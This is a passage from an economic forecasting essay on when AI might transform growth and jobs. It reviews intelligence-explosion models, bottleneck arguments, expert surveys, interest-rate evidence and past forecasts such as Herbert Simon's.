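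The model has no business cycle, and lost jobs don't reduce demand in it. In reality, laid-off workers spend less, so other firms sell less and may lay off workers too. High unemployment would therefore come earlier than in the model, and higher output later. A financial crash that stopped data centre construction would also delay the output gains. So would laws that require a human to do the work, which the model could represent only as slower adoption.

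Displaced workers in the model earn the full wage of their new occupation as soon as they find a job. In practice, people who lose a long-held job and change occupation often take a pay cut of 10% to 20%. Leaving out this pay cut makes the transition look less painful but probably has little effect on when it happens.

Faster research could bring all the dates forward. But in the model, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, partly because research still depends on physical work. The paper describes this as a lower bound, because new ideas in the model don't make AI better at automating tasks.

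## Could AI speed up research enough to bring the date forward?

The shortest capability forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, depend on a feedback loop that the Anthropic Institute's model leaves out. In this loop, AI helps researchers improve AI, the improved AI does more of the next round of research, and each round takes less time than the one before. If this is right, extending today's doubling times will give a date that is too late.

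But ideas get harder to find. AI companies have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and they can't make those gains again. Progress accelerates only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists describe this contest with an idea production equation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

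dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the speed. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

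g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If the amount of research stays the same, the rate of progress g falls as A rises. If research grows at rate n, g settles at λn ÷ β. AI companies have so far kept up the pace by hiring, and Tadepalli estimates that their research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better technology lets each chip do more research, so R grows in proportion to A^η, where η measures the strength of that effect. Then

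g = constant × A^(λη − β)

The return to research, r = λη ÷ β, is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above one, every improvement raises the growth rate and the loop speeds up, but if r is below one, the loop fades.

The return also determines how long an explosion takes. If λ is one and efficiency starts out growing at a rate g0, the equation sends efficiency to infinity after

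t = 1 ÷ ((1 − 1/r) × g0)

The time t roughly indicates how long the loop can run before it reaches physical limits, since no real quantity can become infinite. The table applies the formula to four of the estimates of r that Tadepalli compares, each starting from the recent pace of about 2.5-fold growth a year (g0 = 0.92).

| Basis of the estimate | r | Time per doubling, compared with the previous one | Days to infinity |
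|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 15% longer | Never |
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 | 4% shorter | 6,100 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 13% shorter | 1,900 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 28% shorter | 840 |

The count of days starts when AI does essentially all AI research, so a forecaster has to add the time until then. Even people who agree that an "intelligence explosion" is coming could disagree about whether it takes two years or seventeen.

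### What the estimates say

In the simple equation, enough weak researchers can replace one excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore divides research into tasks and gives two conditions for an explosion. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. It must also get more done per chip, because spreading a fixed stock of chips over more tasks leaves less computing power for each.

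Taking over tasks looks like the easier condition to meet, with an estimated return of 3.45 against a threshold of one. The return on efficiency is only 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, an explosion followed in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli notes that this isn't a 49% probability. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

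The estimate of how much research AI could take over may be too high. It relies on METR's time horizons and assumes that research tasks vary in length the way METR's 96 timed software and research tasks do. Under those assumptions, each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the research that people still do. But METR chose tasks that a program can score, and that remaining research may be much harder to score.

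Because r is so close to one, a 7% fall in λ would make the loop fade. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to expect a fall. A million AI researchers may have to wait for the same experiment to finish, but in standard models, doubling the number of researchers helps by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI still thinks that automated research would probably produce an explosion.

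Even if AI's acceleration of its own research would fade in isolation, feedback from the rest of the economy could sustain it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors. Better software helps people design better chips, which in turn help them write better software, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years, or about 2,200 days.

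This paper probably makes the best economic argument for a date in the first half of the 1,000-to-7,000-day range, but it assumes that AI can do all software research and doesn't predict when it will. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic Institute's. The two papers' results differ so much mainly because the later one leaves out the loop that drives the earlier one.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that users can run with their own assumptions, simulates a feedback loop between AI and economic output. Some output is invested in chips, chip factories and AI research, which increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output again. In the model, doubling the rate of investment in chips more than doubles the cost.

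How fast automation happens in *GATE* depends mostly on how much more compute it takes to automate the last tasks than the first, and there is little evidence about that number. The model omits AI's effect on research outside AI, which makes its growth too slow. It probably makes growth too fast in other ways, because it treats physical tasks like office work, assumes that data never run short, and has a single planner invest in the best interests of consumers. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but checking whether they are true requires other evidence.

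### A measured speed-up

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI decides which experiments to run. It includes eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

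Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final result improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because scores tend to level off late in a project, so a slightly better researcher can then save many hours. A company short of chips would benefit from the faster trend. The slower trend is a better guide for a company that can keep experimenting until the gains run out.

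Jaffe and Sherburn also put their numbers into the AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, or from about 1,300 days away to about 720. They call this substitution naive, and I would not move a forecast that far when the evidence is eight problems and less than a year of the faster trend.

 The problems also give quick, clear feedback, which a good deal of research does not.

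### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect growth to accelerate slowly because production depends on its weakest links. Designing a house faster helps little if the builder can't find an electrician. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, output stays finite even if some tasks are in unlimited supply.

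The size of that limit is easy to work out in an economy with one input, labour. Output Y depends on the amount y of each task:

Y = (sum over all tasks of y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Scale the economy so that there is one unit of labour, spread evenly, and output is 1. Now AI makes a share s of tasks free and unlimited. Since σ is below one, the exponent on y is negative and the free tasks drop out of the sum. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. Substituting this into the equation gives

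maximum output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If s and σ are both 0.5, the ceiling is fourfold. Reaching it takes growth of about 7.5% a year over 7,000 days, or 66% a year over 1,000. The next table shows the ceiling for other values. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, and *GATE* uses 0.61 as its standard value.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
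| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 75% | 7.2-fold | 16-fold | 35-fold |
| 90% | 27-fold | 100-fold | 370-fold |

Jones and Tonetti do a similar calculation and get much smaller gains, with unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP raising output by only 18%. But they hold the inputs to all other tasks fixed, so people who lose office jobs don't move to other work. If they all did, the formula above would give a gain of 78%. The gain therefore depends about as much on how fast people can change occupations as on what AI can do.

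The ceiling constrains long windows more than short ones. Growth of 30% a year for 1,000 days only doubles output, which is possible at σ = 0.5 if 30% of tasks become free. Growth at that rate for 7,000 days would multiply output by 153 and require 92% of tasks to become free. Over 1,000 days, the harder problem is getting firms to use AI and workers to move in time.

The same limit applies within research. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Even if a model proposed a thousand drugs a day, the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials.

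Jones and Tonetti simulate the automation of production and research to see how quickly the weak links might disappear. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. About a month later, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) put growth in 2040 at 13%, using an updated version of the simulation.

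This work therefore includes a transformation within 5,000 days, despite its reputation as the sceptical view. The fast case looks too fast at the start, because it has growth already above 4%, whereas US labour productivity has risen 2.2% a year since 2019. The slow case could equally be too slow, because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks industry automated and when, and assumes that AI will follow the same pattern. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

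### Robots, new tasks and hardware

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same ceiling to argue for explosive growth. If AI makes 90% of tasks free and σ is 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold, and growth would be explosive unless the rise took much longer than a decade. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments, because AI won't be free and nobody knows what share of tasks will stay expensive. If AI supplied only ten times as much of each task as people do now, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold.

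Their second argument is that companies can build AI workers far faster than a population can grow. They estimate that, at 2023 prices, about $15,000 of hardware could do as much computation as a human brain. If software used that hardware as well as the brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow more than 30% a year, even without new technology. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would make up the difference by about 2032.

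The remaining argument applies the research loop to the whole economy. If machines can replace workers, more output buys more machines and more research, which both raise output further. By one estimate, growth keeps accelerating even if doubling all the machines raises output by only about 60%.

All of this depends on robots, because AI that can only do office work leaves construction, care and repairs as bottlenecks. Trammell and Korinek (2023) find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would greatly increase growth, since machines could then build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 figure doesn't include a robot body, and they say a typical industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

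New tasks could push the date either way. They give displaced workers something to do, but if every task is essential, a new task that only people can do adds another bottleneck. If new human work reduced the free share from 50% to 40%, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would fall from fourfold to 2.8-fold. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by treating inventions as better ways to do old tasks, such as using a tractor to till soil. They also tried a version in which new products raise output, and it made many of the same predictions.

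Software can improve for a while without more hardware, and Tadepalli's central estimate is that this progress could just about sustain its own acceleration. But the estimate includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and for training new models, and economists disagree about how far extra thinking can replace the latter. Using better software across the economy also takes hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force.

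More hardware requires more chip factories and power plants, which often take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years only slightly reduce the growth rate the economy eventually reaches. But a two-year delay would take up most of a 1,000-day forecast period.

Regulation raises a similar issue. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is unlikely to block explosive growth, and point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret even though it banned exports and the emigration of skilled workers. They accept that rules could delay AI's effects, but a delay matters less to them because they are asking about the whole century. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%. If that chance were spread evenly over time, it would be about 13% over the next 7,000 days and 2% over the next 1,000. Rapid progress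 since 2023 is a reason to put more of it in the early decades, but they don't say how much.

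## What do economists, forecasters and markets expect?

Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% is the judgement of two people. Larger groups have also estimated AI's economic effects, and most of them expect much smaller ones. The most detailed survey of these groups, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the US public. Most of the results combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average to complete, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

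### Three scenarios for 2030

Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios, which describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it:

- **Slow:** AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but more slowly than most people.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
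- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. AI does years of research in days, weeks or months, and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do the dishes in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%, for a combined 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress. AI experts put that combined chance at 62%, the public at 59% and superforecasters at 55%.

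Some of these answers may already be out of date. Shortly before the survey began, AI had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people a little over two hours. By May 2026, it had the same success rate on tasks that take people 16 hours, so the software part of the moderate scenario could arrive years before 2030. But the scenarios also cover robots, which may well take longer.

### Strong AI, ordinary growth

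The table gives each group's median forecasts. "Overall" means what people actually expect, and "rapid" means what they would expect if the rapid scenario came true.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
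| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030, overall | 61% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| The same, rapid | 59% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2050, overall | 58% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| The same, rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

All the medians are far below explosive growth. Growth of 3.5% a year would resemble the better decades of the twentieth century, even though AI in this scenario has outperformed people at most work for fifteen years.

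The overall forecast of 2.5% is close to current growth but higher than most official forecasts. For 2025 to 2029, eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues list lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s are lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%, mostly because the population is ageing. Economists expect growth in that period to be about a percentage point above those two forecasts. Perhaps half of that difference is due to AI, since the economists forecast 2.0% in the slow scenario.

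In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will be below 1.0% and a 10% chance that it will be above 7.0%. When the survey team combined all the economists' distributions into one, it gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. This threshold is higher because the combined distribution also includes the disagreement between economists. A quarter of the AI experts had a central forecast of 10% growth or more.

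Economists expect labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55.0% if AI progresses rapidly. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 62%. To estimate AI's part in the decline, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation falls to 59.2%. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million. This assumes that AI displaces no one in the slow scenario, so the true number is higher if it does.

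In the rapid scenario, economists expect unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050. They evidently expect many displaced workers to stop looking for work.

The survey collected forecasts of growth up to the start of 2030, about 1,120 days from December 2026, and from the start of 2045, after about 6,600 days. It has no growth forecasts for the 15 years in between, which make up most of the window of 1,000 to 7,000 days. An economist who expected a boom from 2032 to 2042 and ordinary growth afterwards could have given exactly the median answers. The earlier period also ends almost a year before the date of the scenarios. If growth averaged 2.5% in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 3.8% over the next three years for the five-year average to reach the rapid scenario's forecast of 3.3%.

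### What the experts disagree about

Two economists may give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will be or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separate these causes with an invented example. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise.

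A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%

B: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.8%

If B adopted A's probability, B's forecast would rise to 3.8% and most of the gap would disappear, so the two disagree much more about AI than about economics.

The survey team applied the law of total variance to the actual forecasts, which splits the spread of outcomes into parts that add up to 100%. The analysis combines the slow and moderate scenarios because respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario.

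| Share of the total spread, economists | Growth to 2030 | Growth, late 2040s | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
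| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Economists disagree more than fifty times as much about AI's effects as about how soon AI will become capable. Even their disagreement about effects is small compared with how unsure each economist is. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, after comparing published forecasts. He found that people disagree mostly about AI and much less about the economics.

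Both findings could be right about different people. The economists' median forecasts for growth to 2030 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would expect only about 0.1 percentage points more growth, so disagreement about that chance can't matter much among them. For someone who expected 15% growth after rapid progress, the same change would add more than 1.5 percentage points to expected growth. Cunningham's comparison included forecasters who expected growth that high, but the survey had few.

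Respondents may also have pictured different versions of the same scenario, in which case some of their disagreement about effects is disagreement about AI itself. Karger and colleagues think this matters little because, judging by the written explanations, people who departed from the rapid scenario usually did so in the same way, by assuming better software and less capable robots than it described.

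### The reasons they gave

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, summarises respondents' explanations in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists most often wrote that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had. Others pointed to trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. A few thought that rapid progress could reduce output, through war, social collapse or people leaving work in large numbers.

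These are good reasons to expect little by 2030, but some are weak grounds for expecting only 3.5% growth in the late 2040s. Data centres take a few years to build, and by 2045 companies would have had fourteen years to build them. Ageing and political conflict could last that long, and so might slow adoption, since electric motors took 36 years to provide half of factory power.

A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that people used generative AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of US working hours in late 2024. Economists in the survey expect this share to reach 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050, or 24% and 62% in the rapid scenario. Superforecasters expect only 33% by 2050, even in the rapid scenario.

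The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all other factors. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, since it's unclear whether GDP would include production in space.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3%) completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in experience and region. This barely changed the growth forecasts, but it lowered the forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. Weighting cannot correct for attitudes that make people more likely to answer, such as a strong interest in AI.

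A second sample gives some support to the main survey's economic forecasts. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month, asked a shorter version of the same questions. Its 54 economists also forecast 2.5% growth to 2030 and 55% participation in 2050 after rapid progress. Their growth forecast was the same even though they gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The median among the panel's 126 AI experts was 23%, compared with 15%. These chances may be higher because the panel had different members or because AI had improved in the meantime.

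The panel also included 51 computer scientists. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect 5.5% growth in the late 2040s and a participation rate of 50%, and a quarter of them expect a rate of 30% or less.

A more serious problem is that respondents may not have really imagined the rapid scenario. If AI and robots could do nearly everything, the models in the previous section would usually imply much faster growth than 3.5%. The survey prominently showed past growth rates next to each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept answers too close to those rates.

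Two features of the questions make the answers more reasonable than they look. Under the instructions, laws, social norms or slow integration could prevent people from using AI. AI also counted as able to do a task if the computing cost was no more than a professional's pay for the same amount of time, and a firm would gain little by replacing its accountants with AI that costs as much as they do.

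The forecasts for 2030 are also fairly consistent with one another. The share of working hours in which people use AI is 16 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. With the Anthropic Institute's gains of 35% to 57% per task, this extra use would add roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points a year to total factor productivity growth over five years. Economists expect a difference of 1.0 point between the two scenarios.

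The economists are cautious, though, compared with the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. If growth without AI is 2% a year, growth from 2025 to 2029 would average about 2.3% a year in the modest scenario, 3.6% in the substantial one and 7.9% in the extreme one. The economists' overall forecast is a little above the modest scenario, and their forecast if AI progresses rapidly is slightly below the substantial one. With rapid progress, they expect AI to be used almost as much as the extreme scenario assumes, so they must expect much smaller gains from using it, or much less investment.

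### Newer panels of economists

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, a Spanish version of the newspaper's article, reports that 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 countries to see important economic benefits and significant productivity gains from AI within ten years. Most didn't expect a large or lasting rise in unemployment. They thought new jobs would appear, and that AI could help countries with shrinking working-age populations.

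The 54% is the share of economists who expect the benefits to reach many countries, not the probability that AI will transform the economy. An economist who expected huge gains in only the United States and China would not be counted. The article also gives no threshold for "significant", so half a point of extra growth might be enough for one economist and far too little for another.

The World Economic Forum's survey of chief economists has a shorter horizon. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that in September, 69% of them expected AI to bring "meaningful productivity gains" within 12 months. They expected the benefits to reach all industries within three years, or by about September 2029, when the 1,000 days end. They also expected meaningful gains in farming, mining and construction sooner than they had previously. Again, the survey doesn't define "meaningful".

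The same problem affects the Clark Center's poll of leading economists, which asked whether AI would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. Karger and colleagues report that most were unsure how large the effect would be. Their own survey is more useful because every forecast in it has a named statistic and a date, so we will be able to check them.

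### AI researchers and the wording of the question

AI researchers tend to predict when AI will gain particular capabilities. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which is about 7,500 days from December 2026.

Another version of the question asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date was 69 years, or about 25,000 days, later than when the question asked about tasks. This gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task should also be able to do every occupation.

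The word "occupation" may have made researchers think of trust, laws and customers who prefer human workers, although the question was about what machines could do. Or they may have pictured a few hard tasks when they read "every task" and hundreds of unfamiliar jobs when they read "every occupation". Whatever the reason, a forecaster who quotes only 2047 leaves out an equally well-supported answer from the same survey.

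The researchers' forecasts are also unstable. Their date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The survey predates most of the progress in AI agents, so the researchers would probably give earlier dates today.

### What interest rates should show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists trust market prices more than surveys. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using real interest rates, or interest rates adjusted for inflation, to measure expectations about AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so both beliefs should raise real rates.

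The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth in what each person consumes. ρ measures impatience, or how much less people value something because it comes a year later. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone saves one dollar for a year and receives e^r dollars. By then the person is richer, so each dollar is worth only e^(−γg) as much, and impatience reduces its value by a further factor of e^(−ρ). The person is equally happy to save or spend when

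e^r × e^(−γg) × e^(−ρ) = 1

which gives r = ρ + γg. If people also see a yearly risk δ that everyone will die, the formula becomes r = ρ + δ + γg, so a risk of 1% a year adds one percentage point.

Take ρ = 1% and γ = 1. With 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. With 10% growth, it is 11%. Now suppose investors think a boom with 10% growth might start in ten years and last for at least twenty. Without the boom, a bond that pays one dollar in thirty years is worth e^(−0.9), or 41 cents, today. With it, the bond is worth e^(−2.5), or 8 cents, because ten years at 3% and twenty at 11% add up to 250%. If the chance of the boom is p, the price is

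(1 − p) × e^(−0.9) + p × e^(−2.5)

and the yearly yield follows from the price.

| Chance of the boom | Real yield on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A certain boom raises the yield by more than five points, but a 20% chance of one raises it by only 0.6. The bond is worth five times as much if the boom never comes, so its price depends mostly on that possibility. Raising γ to 2 increases the effect of a certain boom to almost eleven points, but a 20% chance still adds only 0.7. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but weak evidence that they give it no serious chance.

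Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was below 2%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They developed the theory later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

The level of interest rates is hard to interpret, however. Even with ordinary growth and no AI boom, the example gives a rate of 3%, which is more than investors were getting. Something else was holding rates down, and nobody knows exactly by how much. Studying how rates change after news about AI avoids part of this problem.

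### What bond prices did

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, describe such a test, using US government bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If new models make investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should rise. Instead, yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds fell, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points. The underlying paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, reports that yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds also fell, and that all three types of bond yield stayed lower for weeks.

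In the simple formula, with γ = 1, a fall of 0.1 points in the 30-year real yield means that investors expect growth to be 0.1 points lower every year for thirty years, or that they see a smaller risk of extinction. Neither is an obvious response to a better AI model. But some releases, even impressive ones, may have disappointed investors who expected more.

Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields are bad news about growth and say the evidence comes from only 17 releases. News about inflation or the central bank can easily move yields by 0.1 points over several weeks. With so few releases, a handful of unrelated events could affect the average. The later study *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) nevertheless describes the average fall as robust.

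### What else moves interest rates

Uncertainty can push rates down even when people expect faster growth. Those who fear a bad outcome save more as a precaution, which the formula can include:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of investors' uncertainty about growth. With ρ = 1% and γ = 2, r is 4.9% if expected growth is 2% and σ is 2%. If AI raises expected growth to 3% but σ to 12%, r falls to 4.1%, because the added uncertainty lowers r by more than the higher expected growth raises it.

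The effect on interest rates also depends on whose income grows. An office worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and cut office pay has good reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper that models people with different prospects. In its main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If this model is right, a bond trader could be certain of explosive growth and still not expect higher rates.

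Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. More of the same food and furniture would make an extra dollar less valuable in 2040. But if AI brought a treatment that added twenty healthy years to people's lives, a dollar in 2040 could be worth more than one today, and people would save to afford the treatment.

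Real interest rates also respond to influences that have little to do with how rich people expect to become. The asset manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may increase demand for safe assets and reduce the extra yield that investors require on long-term bonds. It may also improve the outlook for government finances, because faster growth brings in more tax. These effects would lower rates, while heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes them up. If real rates rose by a percentage point next year, it would be hard to tell whether investors expected a boom or companies needed more money.

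Investors who disagree with the market may also find it hard to correct. Someone convinced that growth will take off in 2035 can bet against long-term bonds, but might bear losses for years before other investors agree. And if the boom makes them rich anyway, the winnings from the bet will matter less to them. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of fast growth weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

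Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths can indicate when investors expect a boom. A 30-year yield combines expectations for the next few years with those for the 2050s, but the 10- and 20-year yields together give the rate for the decade in between. If the 10-year real yield were 2.0% and the 20-year real yield 2.5%, the implied rate for years eleven to twenty would be (20 × 2.5 − 10 × 2.0) ÷ 10, or 3.0%. That period runs from about day 3,650 to day 7,300. If investors expected a boom in the late 2030s, this rate would rise while the 10-year yield stayed almost unchanged, although uncertainty and demand for safe assets would distort this rate as well.

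## How have earlier dated forecasts turned out?

Most of today's forecasts of AI's economic effects can't be graded for years, but some older ones have reached their deadlines. The three best known are about jobs, and people often misquote all three because they confuse what machines would be able to do with what would happen to workers.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence is usually dated to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to a 1960 essay. The twenty years, or about 7,300 days, therefore ended in 1980 or 1985. Machines still can't do all human work, so his forecast was more than forty years too early by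 either date.

Simon's forecast about jobs in the same essay did much better. He expected people to keep working even if machines could do everything, because employers would use machines where their advantage over people was largest. People would keep the work where that advantage was smallest, such as handling things in rough surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem-solving and face-to-face service. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well. Routine office and factory jobs did decline from about 1980.

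Simon foresaw which kinds of work machines would take over, but his other forecasts were mostly too optimistic. In 1957 he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. He also expected the average American family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century, according to Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). Prices rose about fivefold between 1966 and 2000, so that is roughly $150,000 in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the average family earned that year.

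### Frey and Osborne's 47%

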